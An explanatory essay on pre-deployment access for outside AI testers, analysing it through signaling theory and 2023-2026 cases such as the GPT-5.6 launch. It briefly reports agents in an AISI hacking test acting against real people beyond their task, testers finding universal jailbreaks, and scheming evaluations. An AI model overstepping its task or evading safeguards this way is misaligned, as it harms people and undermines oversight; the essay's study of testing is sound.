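# Pre-deployment access for outside testers as a costly commitment by AI developers

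## What is pre-deployment access, and who gets it?

Pre-deployment access is permission for an outsider to examine an AI model before the public can use it. The permission comes from frontier developers, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The outside testers are government institutes or independent organisations that had no part in building the model. They mostly look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a power company's network or grow a virus, and for ways around the safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities.

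Developers run tests of this kind themselves, but outside tests matter because a developer has a financial stake in the results and an outsider, at least in principle, does not. In Britain and the United States, outsiders have generally needed the developer's consent for access. Granting it is therefore a choice, and one with downsides for the developer, so others might learn something about a company from its decision to do so.

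### The testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. According to its website, it is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it taxpayer-funded. In its first year it chose to test only systems that looked likely to match or beat the best existing models on general abilities. AISI argues that a state body can bring national security expertise that private testers lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its access therefore depends on goodwill, and was interrupted in September 2026 when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies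 had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

The American counterpart is CAISI, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. It has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any sort. The new name is the title of the unit's official NIST page and also appears in the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The unit signed its May 2026 agreements as CAISI, and a news item from that summer on the official page still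 uses that name.

CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its official remit also includes serving as industry's main point of contact in the US government, assessing Chinese and other foreign systems, and guarding American technology against "burdensome" regulation abroad. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding.

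Other governments have institutes too. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of an international network set up in 2024, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

Four independent organisations turn up often enough in developers' safety reports to be worth knowing by name:

- METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish without help. Donors fund it. It takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of their models.
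- Apollo Research, in London, looks for scheming, which means a model hiding its aims or abilities from the people who oversee it. It started on philanthropic grants, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri now count it among the firms in Britain's growing testing industry.
- Irregular is a security company that measures how well models can hack. Investors back it and developers are its customers.
- SecureBio, an American non-profit that relies largely on grants, checks whether a model gives real help with dangerous biology, for instance by troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses.

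All of these testers, including AISI and those with no commercial ties, have a reason to go easy on developers because they need developers to give them access again. Irregular has a second reason because developers pay it, so there is some basis for trusting it least. Funding from donors or taxpayers removes only the financial reason.

### One test, from agreement to launch

CAISI's process for testing a new model starts well before the model exists, with a memorandum of understanding in which CAISI and the developer set out what they intend to do. These memoranda are usually private. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024, the public got a press release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, complained that the release named no consequences for a company that disregards the results and didn't define which findings would call for action.

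The developer then gives the testers access to a nearly finished version of the model, usually by letting them send requests to a copy on the developer's own servers. Testers normally don't get the weights, the files of numbers that make up the model and that a thief would most want. The developer may keep adjusting the model until launch, so the tested version can differ from the one customers use.

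Testers often receive a second version of the model. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it is capable of doing so. A version without safeguards can show this. Testers still need the ordinary version to find out how easily a criminal could get past the refusals. Not every tester gets both versions, and testers also differ widely in how much time, information and internal data they are given.

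Testers run several kinds of test. In some, a computer automatically asks the model questions with known answers, often thousands of them. In others, the model works as an agent, a program that takes many steps on its own, on a task such as breaking into a practice network. In a third kind, people spend days trying to write prompts that get past the model's safeguards. AISI has written free testing software called Inspect, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, so results from different testers are at least somewhat comparable. CAISI can bring in evaluators from across the government and can test in classified settings, which no private tester could offer.

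Running the tests can be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet connection to take sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most testing by the start of October. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the fixes, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. A developer sharing an unreleased model would presumably want to know about these fixes.

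After the runs, the tester sends its findings to the developer privately. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI's findings help companies decide how to deploy their models, and some also go to national security officials. Detailed results and methods stay private. The trade association techUK (2024) attributed this to the risk of manipulation, since a developer that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass them.

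The developer decides what happens next. It might strengthen a filter, retrain the model, delay the launch, or do nothing. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements". Haven notes that the tester learns far more if the two sides talk throughout, but this takes more staff time for both. Merely submitting a model and waiting disrupts the developer's schedule very little, though the testing probably finds less.

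At launch, the developer publishes a system card, its report on the model's tests and risks. Because the developer writes the card, it decides how much to say about an outside test, which may get several pages or one sentence saying that it took place. Sometimes the testers also publish their own account. The British and American institutes did so in December 2024 for OpenAI's model o1, which they had tested together for abilities in hacking, biology and software development.

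CAISI, the American tester, has published less lately. ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. NIST's list of updates does include assessments of recent Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had already released that model's weights for anyone to download, so CAISI didn't need permission to test it. The public now hears least about the tests that depend on access. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and unreleased models usually have no system card to read either.

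### The promises, 2023 to 2026

Developers first promised outside testing as a group in July 2023, at the White House. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, committed to internal and external security testing of their systems before release, carried out in part by independent experts. The companies did not name the testers or set a minimum for how much access the experts would get.

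That November Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had asked developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, and at the summit several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models. This promise was more definite than the one in Washington because the new British institute was there to take up the access. Arranging that access proved awkward, and by the following summer it was unclear whether every company had provided it. Haven quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told Politico in April 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

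The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. They also promised to assess their models' risks before deployment and to take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". That wording lets a company decide when an outside evaluation is called for, so it could skip one and still claim to have kept its promise.

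The first American agreements followed in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic committed to sharing models with the US institute before and after release. The official description was "collaboration on AI safety research, testing and evaluation". On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the two older partnerships were still running under updated memoranda. In the 2026 announcement, CAISI referred to national security and "the state of international AI competition", where the 2024 announcement had referred to safety. CAISI also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

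Most recently, on 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump said he wanted "tremendous self-policing" from the companies, but by early November the administration had not said how it would check this. An executive order on AI in June had also put pressure on developers.

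Over these three years, the promises became more specific about who does the testing but harder for outsiders to check. The 2023 and Seoul commitments are public but vague. The agreements with CAISI name a tester and a stage of development, but to check whether a company had kept its agreement, an outsider would first need to see the text.

### What access costs the developer

Signing such an agreement is cheap. Acting on it can cost a developer in four ways.

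- **Time.** Testers need days or weeks with a nearly finished model, and a developer that waits for their results may launch later than it could have, perhaps later than a rival.
- **Secrecy.** People outside the company learn what an unreleased product can do, and sometimes how it works, which competitors and foreign governments would like to know as well.
- **Reputation.** A tester may find something embarrassing, and the finding may become public around launch, when customers and journalists are paying the most attention.
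- **Legal exposure.** A written warning that reached the developer before release could turn up later in court, as evidence that the company knew of a danger and went ahead.

None of these costs has to be large. A developer could give testers three days with the ordinary model, promise them nothing about the results, and describe the testing warmly in its system card. Another could give testers a version without safeguards months ahead and delay the launch until they had finished. Both could truthfully say that they grant pre-deployment access. A company that cares a great deal about safety might willingly accept the full costs, but so might a company that cares very little, if the costs are low enough or if refusing would look worse. This raises the question of whether granting access reveals anything about the developer.

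## When does a cost make a developer's commitment believable?

Every leading developer says that it takes safety seriously. Some presumably mean it more than others, but their statements read much the same, since a careless company can make the same claims as a careful one. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they cost nothing to make and the listener can't check them.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, credits the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel with showing that communication can be more precise when the speaker and the listener want similar things. A developer and a regulator both want to avoid a disaster, so a developer's warning that its own model is dangerous deserves some belief. But the two often disagree about how soon to launch and how much regulation there should be, and on those questions a developer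 that cares little about safety has a strong reason to sound as if it cares a lot. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, concludes that statements of ethical commitment cannot on their own be signals of ethical intent. They would have to accompany ethical behaviour reliably, so it matters how easily a company could make the statement without behaving ethically.

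Customers and regulators would like stronger evidence than a developer's promises. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage says the same of competitors, because a company can more easily be cautious when it knows that its rivals are being cautious too.

In this section, a developer is committed if it would accept real losses to keep its models safe, whether or not anyone is watching. Outsiders can't see whether a developer is committed, but they can see some of what it does. A costly signal is an action that gives them reason to believe the developer is committed, because an uncommitted one wouldn't accept the losses the action brings.

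### Costs that separate developers

The theory began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which describes an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them but can see how much education they have. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example, but the employer can still learn something about applicants' productivity from it if less productive people have to work harder to get it.

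Spence put numbers on this. A less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive worker *y*, counting time and effort as well as money, and costs the more productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everybody else. Now each worker does the sums:

- The less productive worker skips education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means that *y\** is more than 1.
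- The more productive worker gets educated if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief about educated people turns out to be right.

The same arithmetic applies to outside testing. Suppose a reputation for being committed is worth 100 to any developer, because it brings customers, recruits and friendlier regulators, and a thorough outside test costs a committed developer 60 and an uncommitted one 130. The committed developer gains a net 40 by submitting its model, while the uncommitted one would lose 30 and so refuses. Observers can then tell the two apart, which economists call a separating outcome.

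If the test costs both developers 60, each expects to gain 40 by submitting, so both submit and observers can't tell which one is committed. This is called a pooling outcome. The committed developer's cost is the same as before, so the size of that cost can't have been what made its commitment believable. Its commitment was believable because the test cost the other developer more. Spence calls it the critical assumption that a signal costs less for those who have more of the hidden quality, since otherwise everyone will invest in the signal in the same way.

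Pooling, in which committed and uncommitted developers both submit to testing, can last a long time. Once observers notice that everybody submits, they will give each developer that does so only average trust. If they think that 70% of developers are committed, that trust is worth about 70, which is still more than the test's cost of 60. Both kinds of developer will then keep submitting, as long as observers assume that any developer that refuses is uncommitted. If observers think that only half of developers are committed, average trust is worth 50, which is less than the test costs. Spence found that pooling can also last in the job market, where employers can go on demanding a qualification that gives them no information about applicants. So if nearly every developer accepts testing, that alone doesn't show that any of them is committed.

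The same test would cost an uncommitted developer more than a committed one. The uncommitted developer has probably done less to prevent problems, so it should expect worse findings, and it may also come under pressure to fix things it would rather leave alone. The committed developer benefits from the findings because it wants to know about dangers in its model anyway. Spence similarly allows for a student who enjoys education and so faces a lower net cost. This benefit may well be the biggest difference between the two developers, since a week's delay is equally long for both.

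The reward for being believed matters as much as the costs. If it were 150 instead of 100, perhaps because a government had started giving large contracts to trusted developers, the uncommitted developer would gain 20 after its costs of 130, and outsiders could again not tell the two developers apart. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) encounter this problem on a much larger scale when they consider how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a cost that only conveys information will struggle to separate a restrained country from an aggressive one, because the aggressive country has so much to gain that it would bear the cost and wait for its opportunity. Developers that expect enormous profits from AI might reason in the same way.

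A signal also has to be available in the right size. Spence describes a case where students can get only one unit of education or three. One unit is too little to deter less productive students, and three is more than the higher wage justifies even for more productive ones, so education can't signal productivity. Access to a model could have the same problem. Almost any developer could tolerate three days of testing through its own servers, but almost none would hand over the weights, so a useful signal would have to be some level of access in between.

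A longer test might sort developers no better than a shorter one, but it could still find a dangerous flaw. In that respect, testing is a better signal than education in Spence's model, where raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts workers no better and only uses up more of their effort.

### Publishing the results

Besides granting access, a developer could try to earn trust by showing people what the testers found. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the logic of such disclosure in 1981 for cases where sellers can stay silent but can't lie, for instance because the law punishes fraud. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, their key insight was that sellers of better products have an incentive to disclose things that sellers of worse ones could not truthfully claim.

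Suppose models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each developer knows its own score, and proving it is free. If nobody publishes, observers assume an average of 5, so every developer above 5 does better by publishing. Observers then infer that the silent developers score between 0 and 5, and assume an average of 2.5 for them. Now every developer above 2.5 wants to publish, the average for silent developers drops to 1.25, and so on, until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling. Developers publish without a law requiring it, because observers assume that those who stay silent have low scores.

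Costs stop the process early. This is the point that later economists took from Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*. Say that proving a score costs 2. Somewhere there is a developer with a score of *t* for whom publishing and silence are equally good. If it publishes, it gets *t* − 2. If it stays silent, observers put it among the developers between 0 and *t*, whose average is *t*/2. So:

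*t* − 2 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 4.

If publishing costs 2, a developer with a score of 5 nets 3 by publishing and would get only 2 by keeping quiet, so it publishes. A developer with a score of 3 would net only 1 by publishing, so it keeps quiet. Every developer below 4 does the same, and observers treat a 3.9 like a 0. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 5 it reaches 10 and nobody publishes. Even moderate testing costs could therefore keep a large share of developers' scores hidden.

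Jovanovic thought that free markets produce too much disclosure of this kind and found no support for making it compulsory, but warned that this result seems to depend on assuming that nobody can misrepresent anything. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because developers write their own system cards and, as Brundage mentions, a lab could deceptively choose which model to show outside auditors. Brundage's standard for testing included giving outsiders high confidence that a developer's statements about risk are complete and accurate. Writing before the 2024 US election, when the testing institutes were very new, Brundage judged that no pre-deployment testing in the industry had come close to meeting the overall standard.

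Silence is also harder to interpret than the model suggests. Observers need to know that there are results to publish, and the agreements between developers and CAISI, the American government's testers, often don't make this clear. A developer may also give an innocent reason for publishing nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said that the model didn't need one because it was not a "frontier" model. An outsider could hardly tell whether there was bad news or no news. Fortune also suggested that Anthropic's openness about disturbing behaviour by its model Claude Opus 4 could make other companies less forthcoming, since they would want to avoid a similar backlash. Unravelling instead requires observers to think worse of the company that published nothing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review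 of the evidence, found that unravelling often fails to happen in markets for ordinary products.

Even if a developer disclosed everything, observers would learn directly about the model and only indirectly about the developer. A careless company can get lucky and produce a harmless model, and a careful company's model may be so capable that its test results are alarming.

### Paying now or paying later

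When a developer incurs a cost also affects what observers can conclude. This part of the theory comes from the study of war and diplomacy, where governments often make threats and promises that others have reason to doubt. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces one solution back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that states can make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands.

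*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can make a commitment believable. Mobilising troops sinks costs, because the money is gone whatever happens next. Making a public threat ties the leader's hands, because voters will punish a failure to follow through. Tying hands costs nothing if the leader does follow through.

For a developer, the equivalent would be a public promise not to launch a model until outside testers have finished with it. A committed developer expects to keep the promise, so it expects to lose very little by making it, beyond the cost of the testing itself. An uncommitted developer can foresee being tempted to break the promise, so it has to count embarrassment as a likely cost. The promise therefore creates the difference in cost that Spence's theory requires.

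A developer's commitment is believable only if somebody can catch the developer breaking it. The 2024 Seoul commitments promise to take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves very little that observers could call a breach. The public cannot check a private memorandum at all, though the government that signed it might still object to a breach. The embarrassment of being caught also has to outweigh whatever the developer would gain by breaking its word. Patell and Guest point out that otherwise an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had the advantage it wanted, and then go back on its word. A developer could likewise submit five ordinary models for testing and skip the sixth, the one that worried people. They add that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, so a signal that was honest when sent may stop being reliable. The same is surely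 true of companies, which may get a new chief executive or new investors who want their money back.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that Fearon's two methods belong to a set of four. Costs differ in whether they fall before or after the promise comes due, and in whether they depend on the sender keeping it. Combining these distinctions adds instalment costs, which the sender will keep incurring in the future whether or not it keeps the promise, and reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can recover by following through.

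Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X was threatening to go to war with Country Z over territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives their average ratings, with an example of what each kind of cost might be in outside testing.

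| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Possible example in outside testing | Rating at cost 0 / 2 / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | In advance, with no refund | Staff time spent preparing a model for testers | 3.42 / 2.99 / 4.27 |
| Reducible | In advance, but keeping the promise recovers it | A secure system for testers that makes each later test cheaper | 3.11 / 4.04 / 4.95 |
| Instalment | Later, whether or not it keeps the promise | A long contract for staff who work with testers | 4.00 / 3.85 / 4.35 |
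| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Public anger at an untested launch | 4.45 / 4.18 / 4.91 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs were more convincing than no cost when they were small. Large costs clearly helped for every kind except instalments, where the evidence was weak. If people judge AI companies in the same way, a developer that accepts only a little inconvenience for its testers will get almost no credit for it. But the experiment used threats of war between imaginary countries, which are very different from software testing, and it measured what people believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe. In an earlier experiment by Quek, determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents backed down just as often without one.

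Credibility also depends on the audience. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament and found that sunk costs and tied hands both made signals more credible to them. But the politicians differed a lot in how credible they found a signal, and this depended more on their general views about foreign policy than on their military or political experience. A regulator who already distrusts technology companies may likewise be hard to convince.

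### The case of OpenAI and Anthropic

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. Most of it concerns governments. It counts public commitments to test and evaluate models as tied hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. But one of its three case studies looks at how companies released their language models, and compares OpenAI with Anthropic. The comparison was awkward because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

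OpenAI's signal was the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks in some detail. According to the study, the card did less than it might have to convince people of the company's commitment to safety. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few months earlier, and the scramble this appeared to set off among its competitors overshadowed the card. People judge a company by everything it does, including things it never meant as a signal. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* includes this among its general lessons and warns that companies may see the costs differently from governments.

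Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. The study classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and concluded that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since explained the decision on a podcast. An early version of Claude existed in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Amodei said that releasing it could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks, according to NDTV. He said that the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, while "probably the world gained a few months", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

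That is a large cost, and it supports the study's reading. The delay would have hurt an uncommitted company more, because it would have lost the same customers without the consolation of having slowed a race that it worried about. But a company whose product wasn't ready, or that lacked the computers to serve millions of users, would have lost little by waiting and could have described the wait as restraint afterwards. Outsiders can't see an unreleased model, so they depend heavily on Anthropic's own account of what it had and why it waited. Outside testing has an advantage here, because someone outside the company has seen the model.

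A more recent case has some of the same ambiguity. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the general public because of its hacking abilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology partners got access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, but telling the world that it had built an extraordinarily powerful model was also good advertising, whatever the motive.

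### Commitment, quality and wealth

Spence noted that a signal can work for some types of job and not for others, because its cost may fall with one ability and be unrelated to another. Developers also differ in their commitment to safety, the quality of their models and how much money they have, and any of these can change what a test costs them.

First, differences in wealth can make testing a misleading sign of commitment. Suppose a committed start-up would run short of cash if its launch slipped by a month, so testing costs it 130. A rich, uncommitted company has plenty of other products to sell and loses only 60. If trust is still worth 100, the rich company submits its model and the start-up refuses, so anyone who takes testing as a sign of commitment will be wrong about both.

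The quality of a developer's model can also make outside testing easy to accept, even if the developer doesn't care much about safety. If the model is far ahead of the competition, the developer can wait for testers without much risk of being overtaken. If the model is weak, the developer has little to fear from testers because there are few dangerous abilities for them to find.

Lost time, leaked secrets, bad publicity and legal trouble can each make a developer's commitment believable, but only if the burden is heavier for a developer that cares less about safety than for one that cares more, assuming the two are about equally rich and have about equally good models.

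## How much does outside testing delay a launch?

Outside testing doesn't always delay a launch, because testers can work while the developer builds filters, sets prices and writes the system card. It causes a delay only when the developer could have released the model but holds it back to let testers finish or to fix problems they found.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often testing delays a launch, because developers don't usually announce when a model could have gone on sale. They do sometimes disclose how much time the testers had.

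### How long testers get

METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, got an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. OpenAI released o3 two months later. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reports that METR said it had "relatively little time" to test o3, less than it had spent on o1, an earlier OpenAI flagship. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its testing, and TechTwisted linked this to competition.

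After that the periods got longer. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. Four private organisations began attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, 36 days before OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI dealt with all of the organisations' findings before launch. These figures are weak evidence of a trend across the industry, because they all come from one developer and the private organisations were doing a different job from METR's.

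The limited preview of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that outside testing delays a launch. METR published its report on the model on 26 June, the day the preview began, so OpenAI can't have kept the model in preview to wait for METR. Some businesses had the model for much longer. The chief executive of one start-up, MagicPath AI, wrote on launch day of having tested it "for months", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. Safety testers could presumably have a model for months too without delaying its launch.

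If outside testers start early, the model keeps changing while they work. SecureBio, which tests for dangerous biology, examined two pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 as well as one with reduced safeguards. A developer can avoid this problem by giving testers only the final version, but it is then much more likely to have to wait for them. METR has also done some work on a separate timetable, which needn't delay any launch. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises from 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October, separately from its reports on individual models.

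Fixing problems can take longer than finding them. AISI, the British government's testers, tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. It found some in every round, often within hours. OpenAI then had to reproduce and block each one, and AISI could try again. A developer that gives testers only a few days could therefore still delay its launch by weeks if it decides to fix what they find first.

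### The argument over 90 days

In May and June 2026 the White House and the AI industry argued about how long the government should have with a new model. A draft executive order, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed up to 90 days. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

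Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that companies had pushed for 14 days and that 30 was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes the push to "some industry officials". But the number 14 may have come from the government. techyes' *Trump ai executive order*, citing the New York Times, describes an earlier version under which companies could share models 14 to 90 days before release. If that is right, 14 was the bottom of the government's own range, though companies may then have pushed for it.

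Reports also disagree about whether the 90 days were compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a "90-day mandatory" review, while SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote of "at least 90 days" but said participation would be voluntary. The draft that Trump rejected, which Gizmodo published, made the framework voluntary, set 90 days as the maximum, and ruled out any licensing requirement in a separate clause. The confusion may come from older proposals. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that officials had considered requiring early access, but Bloomberg's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reports that they had dropped the idea of compulsory approval by 8 May.

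The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found that the only substantive difference between the rejected draft and the signed order was the number of days. So the industry was bargaining over the maximum length of a review that any company could decline. That seems odd unless companies expected the maximum to become the norm and refusal to become awkward. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned the president that a voluntary review could become mandatory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts.

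The bargaining shows that some companies cared a lot about the difference between two weeks and three months. It can't be used to measure how much they objected to delay alone, because they had other objections too. The industry worried that a long American review could slow products and stop companies from sharing models with allied countries' testers, according to The Washington Times (2026).

The length of the delay depends heavily on whether testers work at the same time or one after another. If two institutes each need three weeks, the developer waits three weeks when they work at the same time. If one has to finish before the other starts, the developer waits six weeks or leaves the second one out. In September, AISI had to wait for US agencies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing twice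 within a month.

The public may also wait longer than the 30 days. That period ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", a small group given early access to strengthen their own defences, and the public gets it later. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard to know how much of the 30 days the agencies use.

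### The GPT-5.6 launch

GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case of a government delaying a model's launch while testing it. In late June 2026, before the new framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model's capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

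OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent the government names, and the government gave feedback. The company complained publicly that the arrangement shouldn't become the "long-term default", but called it the quickest way to a broad release.

CAISI, the American testing body, then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this and said that companies needed no such permission, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman said that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

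OpenAI's documents don't make clear what those changes were. In the June system card, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough "for the preview period". In the July card, it judged them good enough for everyone and added accounts of the attacks by AISI and the private testers. The July card doesn't mention CAISI. OpenAI's monitors caught 81.6% of the dangerous hacking material in a set of difficult examples according to the June card, and 80.6% according to the July card, though the figure for users' prompts alone rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. Altman's changes may have improved something these figures don't measure, or OpenAI may have made the examples harder between the two cards.

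The preview of GPT-5.6 began 13 days before the public release, so it delayed that release by at most 13 days, assuming that OpenAI would otherwise have launched fully on 26 June. A delay close to the full 13 days seems more likely than a much shorter one. OpenAI said that it was starting with a preview at the government's request, and it kept testing after the July launch, so it could probably have launched in June and tested afterwards. However, Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported on the first day of the preview that OpenAI planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before launch. If OpenAI would have waited for those anyway, the government's request hardly delayed the launch.

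Testing and political clearance happened over the same two weeks, so the 13-day delay can't be divided cleanly between them. Vetting customers by name was part of clearance and had nothing to do with measuring the model. The other work looks like real testing, but it doesn't seem to have determined when the wait ended. OpenAI launched even though AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in its latest round and expected to find more. The launch came once the government had no more objections, which suggests that clearance determined the length of the delay.

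### What a month of waiting costs

Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was bringing in about $50 billion a year, which is roughly $137 million a day. A 30-day wait doesn't cost 30 times that, because customers keep paying for the existing models. It costs only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in:

cost of delay = days of waiting × daily revenue × share of revenue that the new model would add

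Outsiders don't know that last share, so the table uses three possible values. Its final column shows how far the best models would advance during the wait. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, a wait of *d* days multiplies the length by 2 to the power of *d*/110.

| Wait | Cost if the model adds 2% | Cost if it adds 10% | Cost if it adds 25% | Growth in task length |
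|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $38 million | $190 million | $480 million | 9% |
| 30 days | $82 million | $410 million | $1.0 billion | 21% |
| 90 days | $250 million | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion | 76% |

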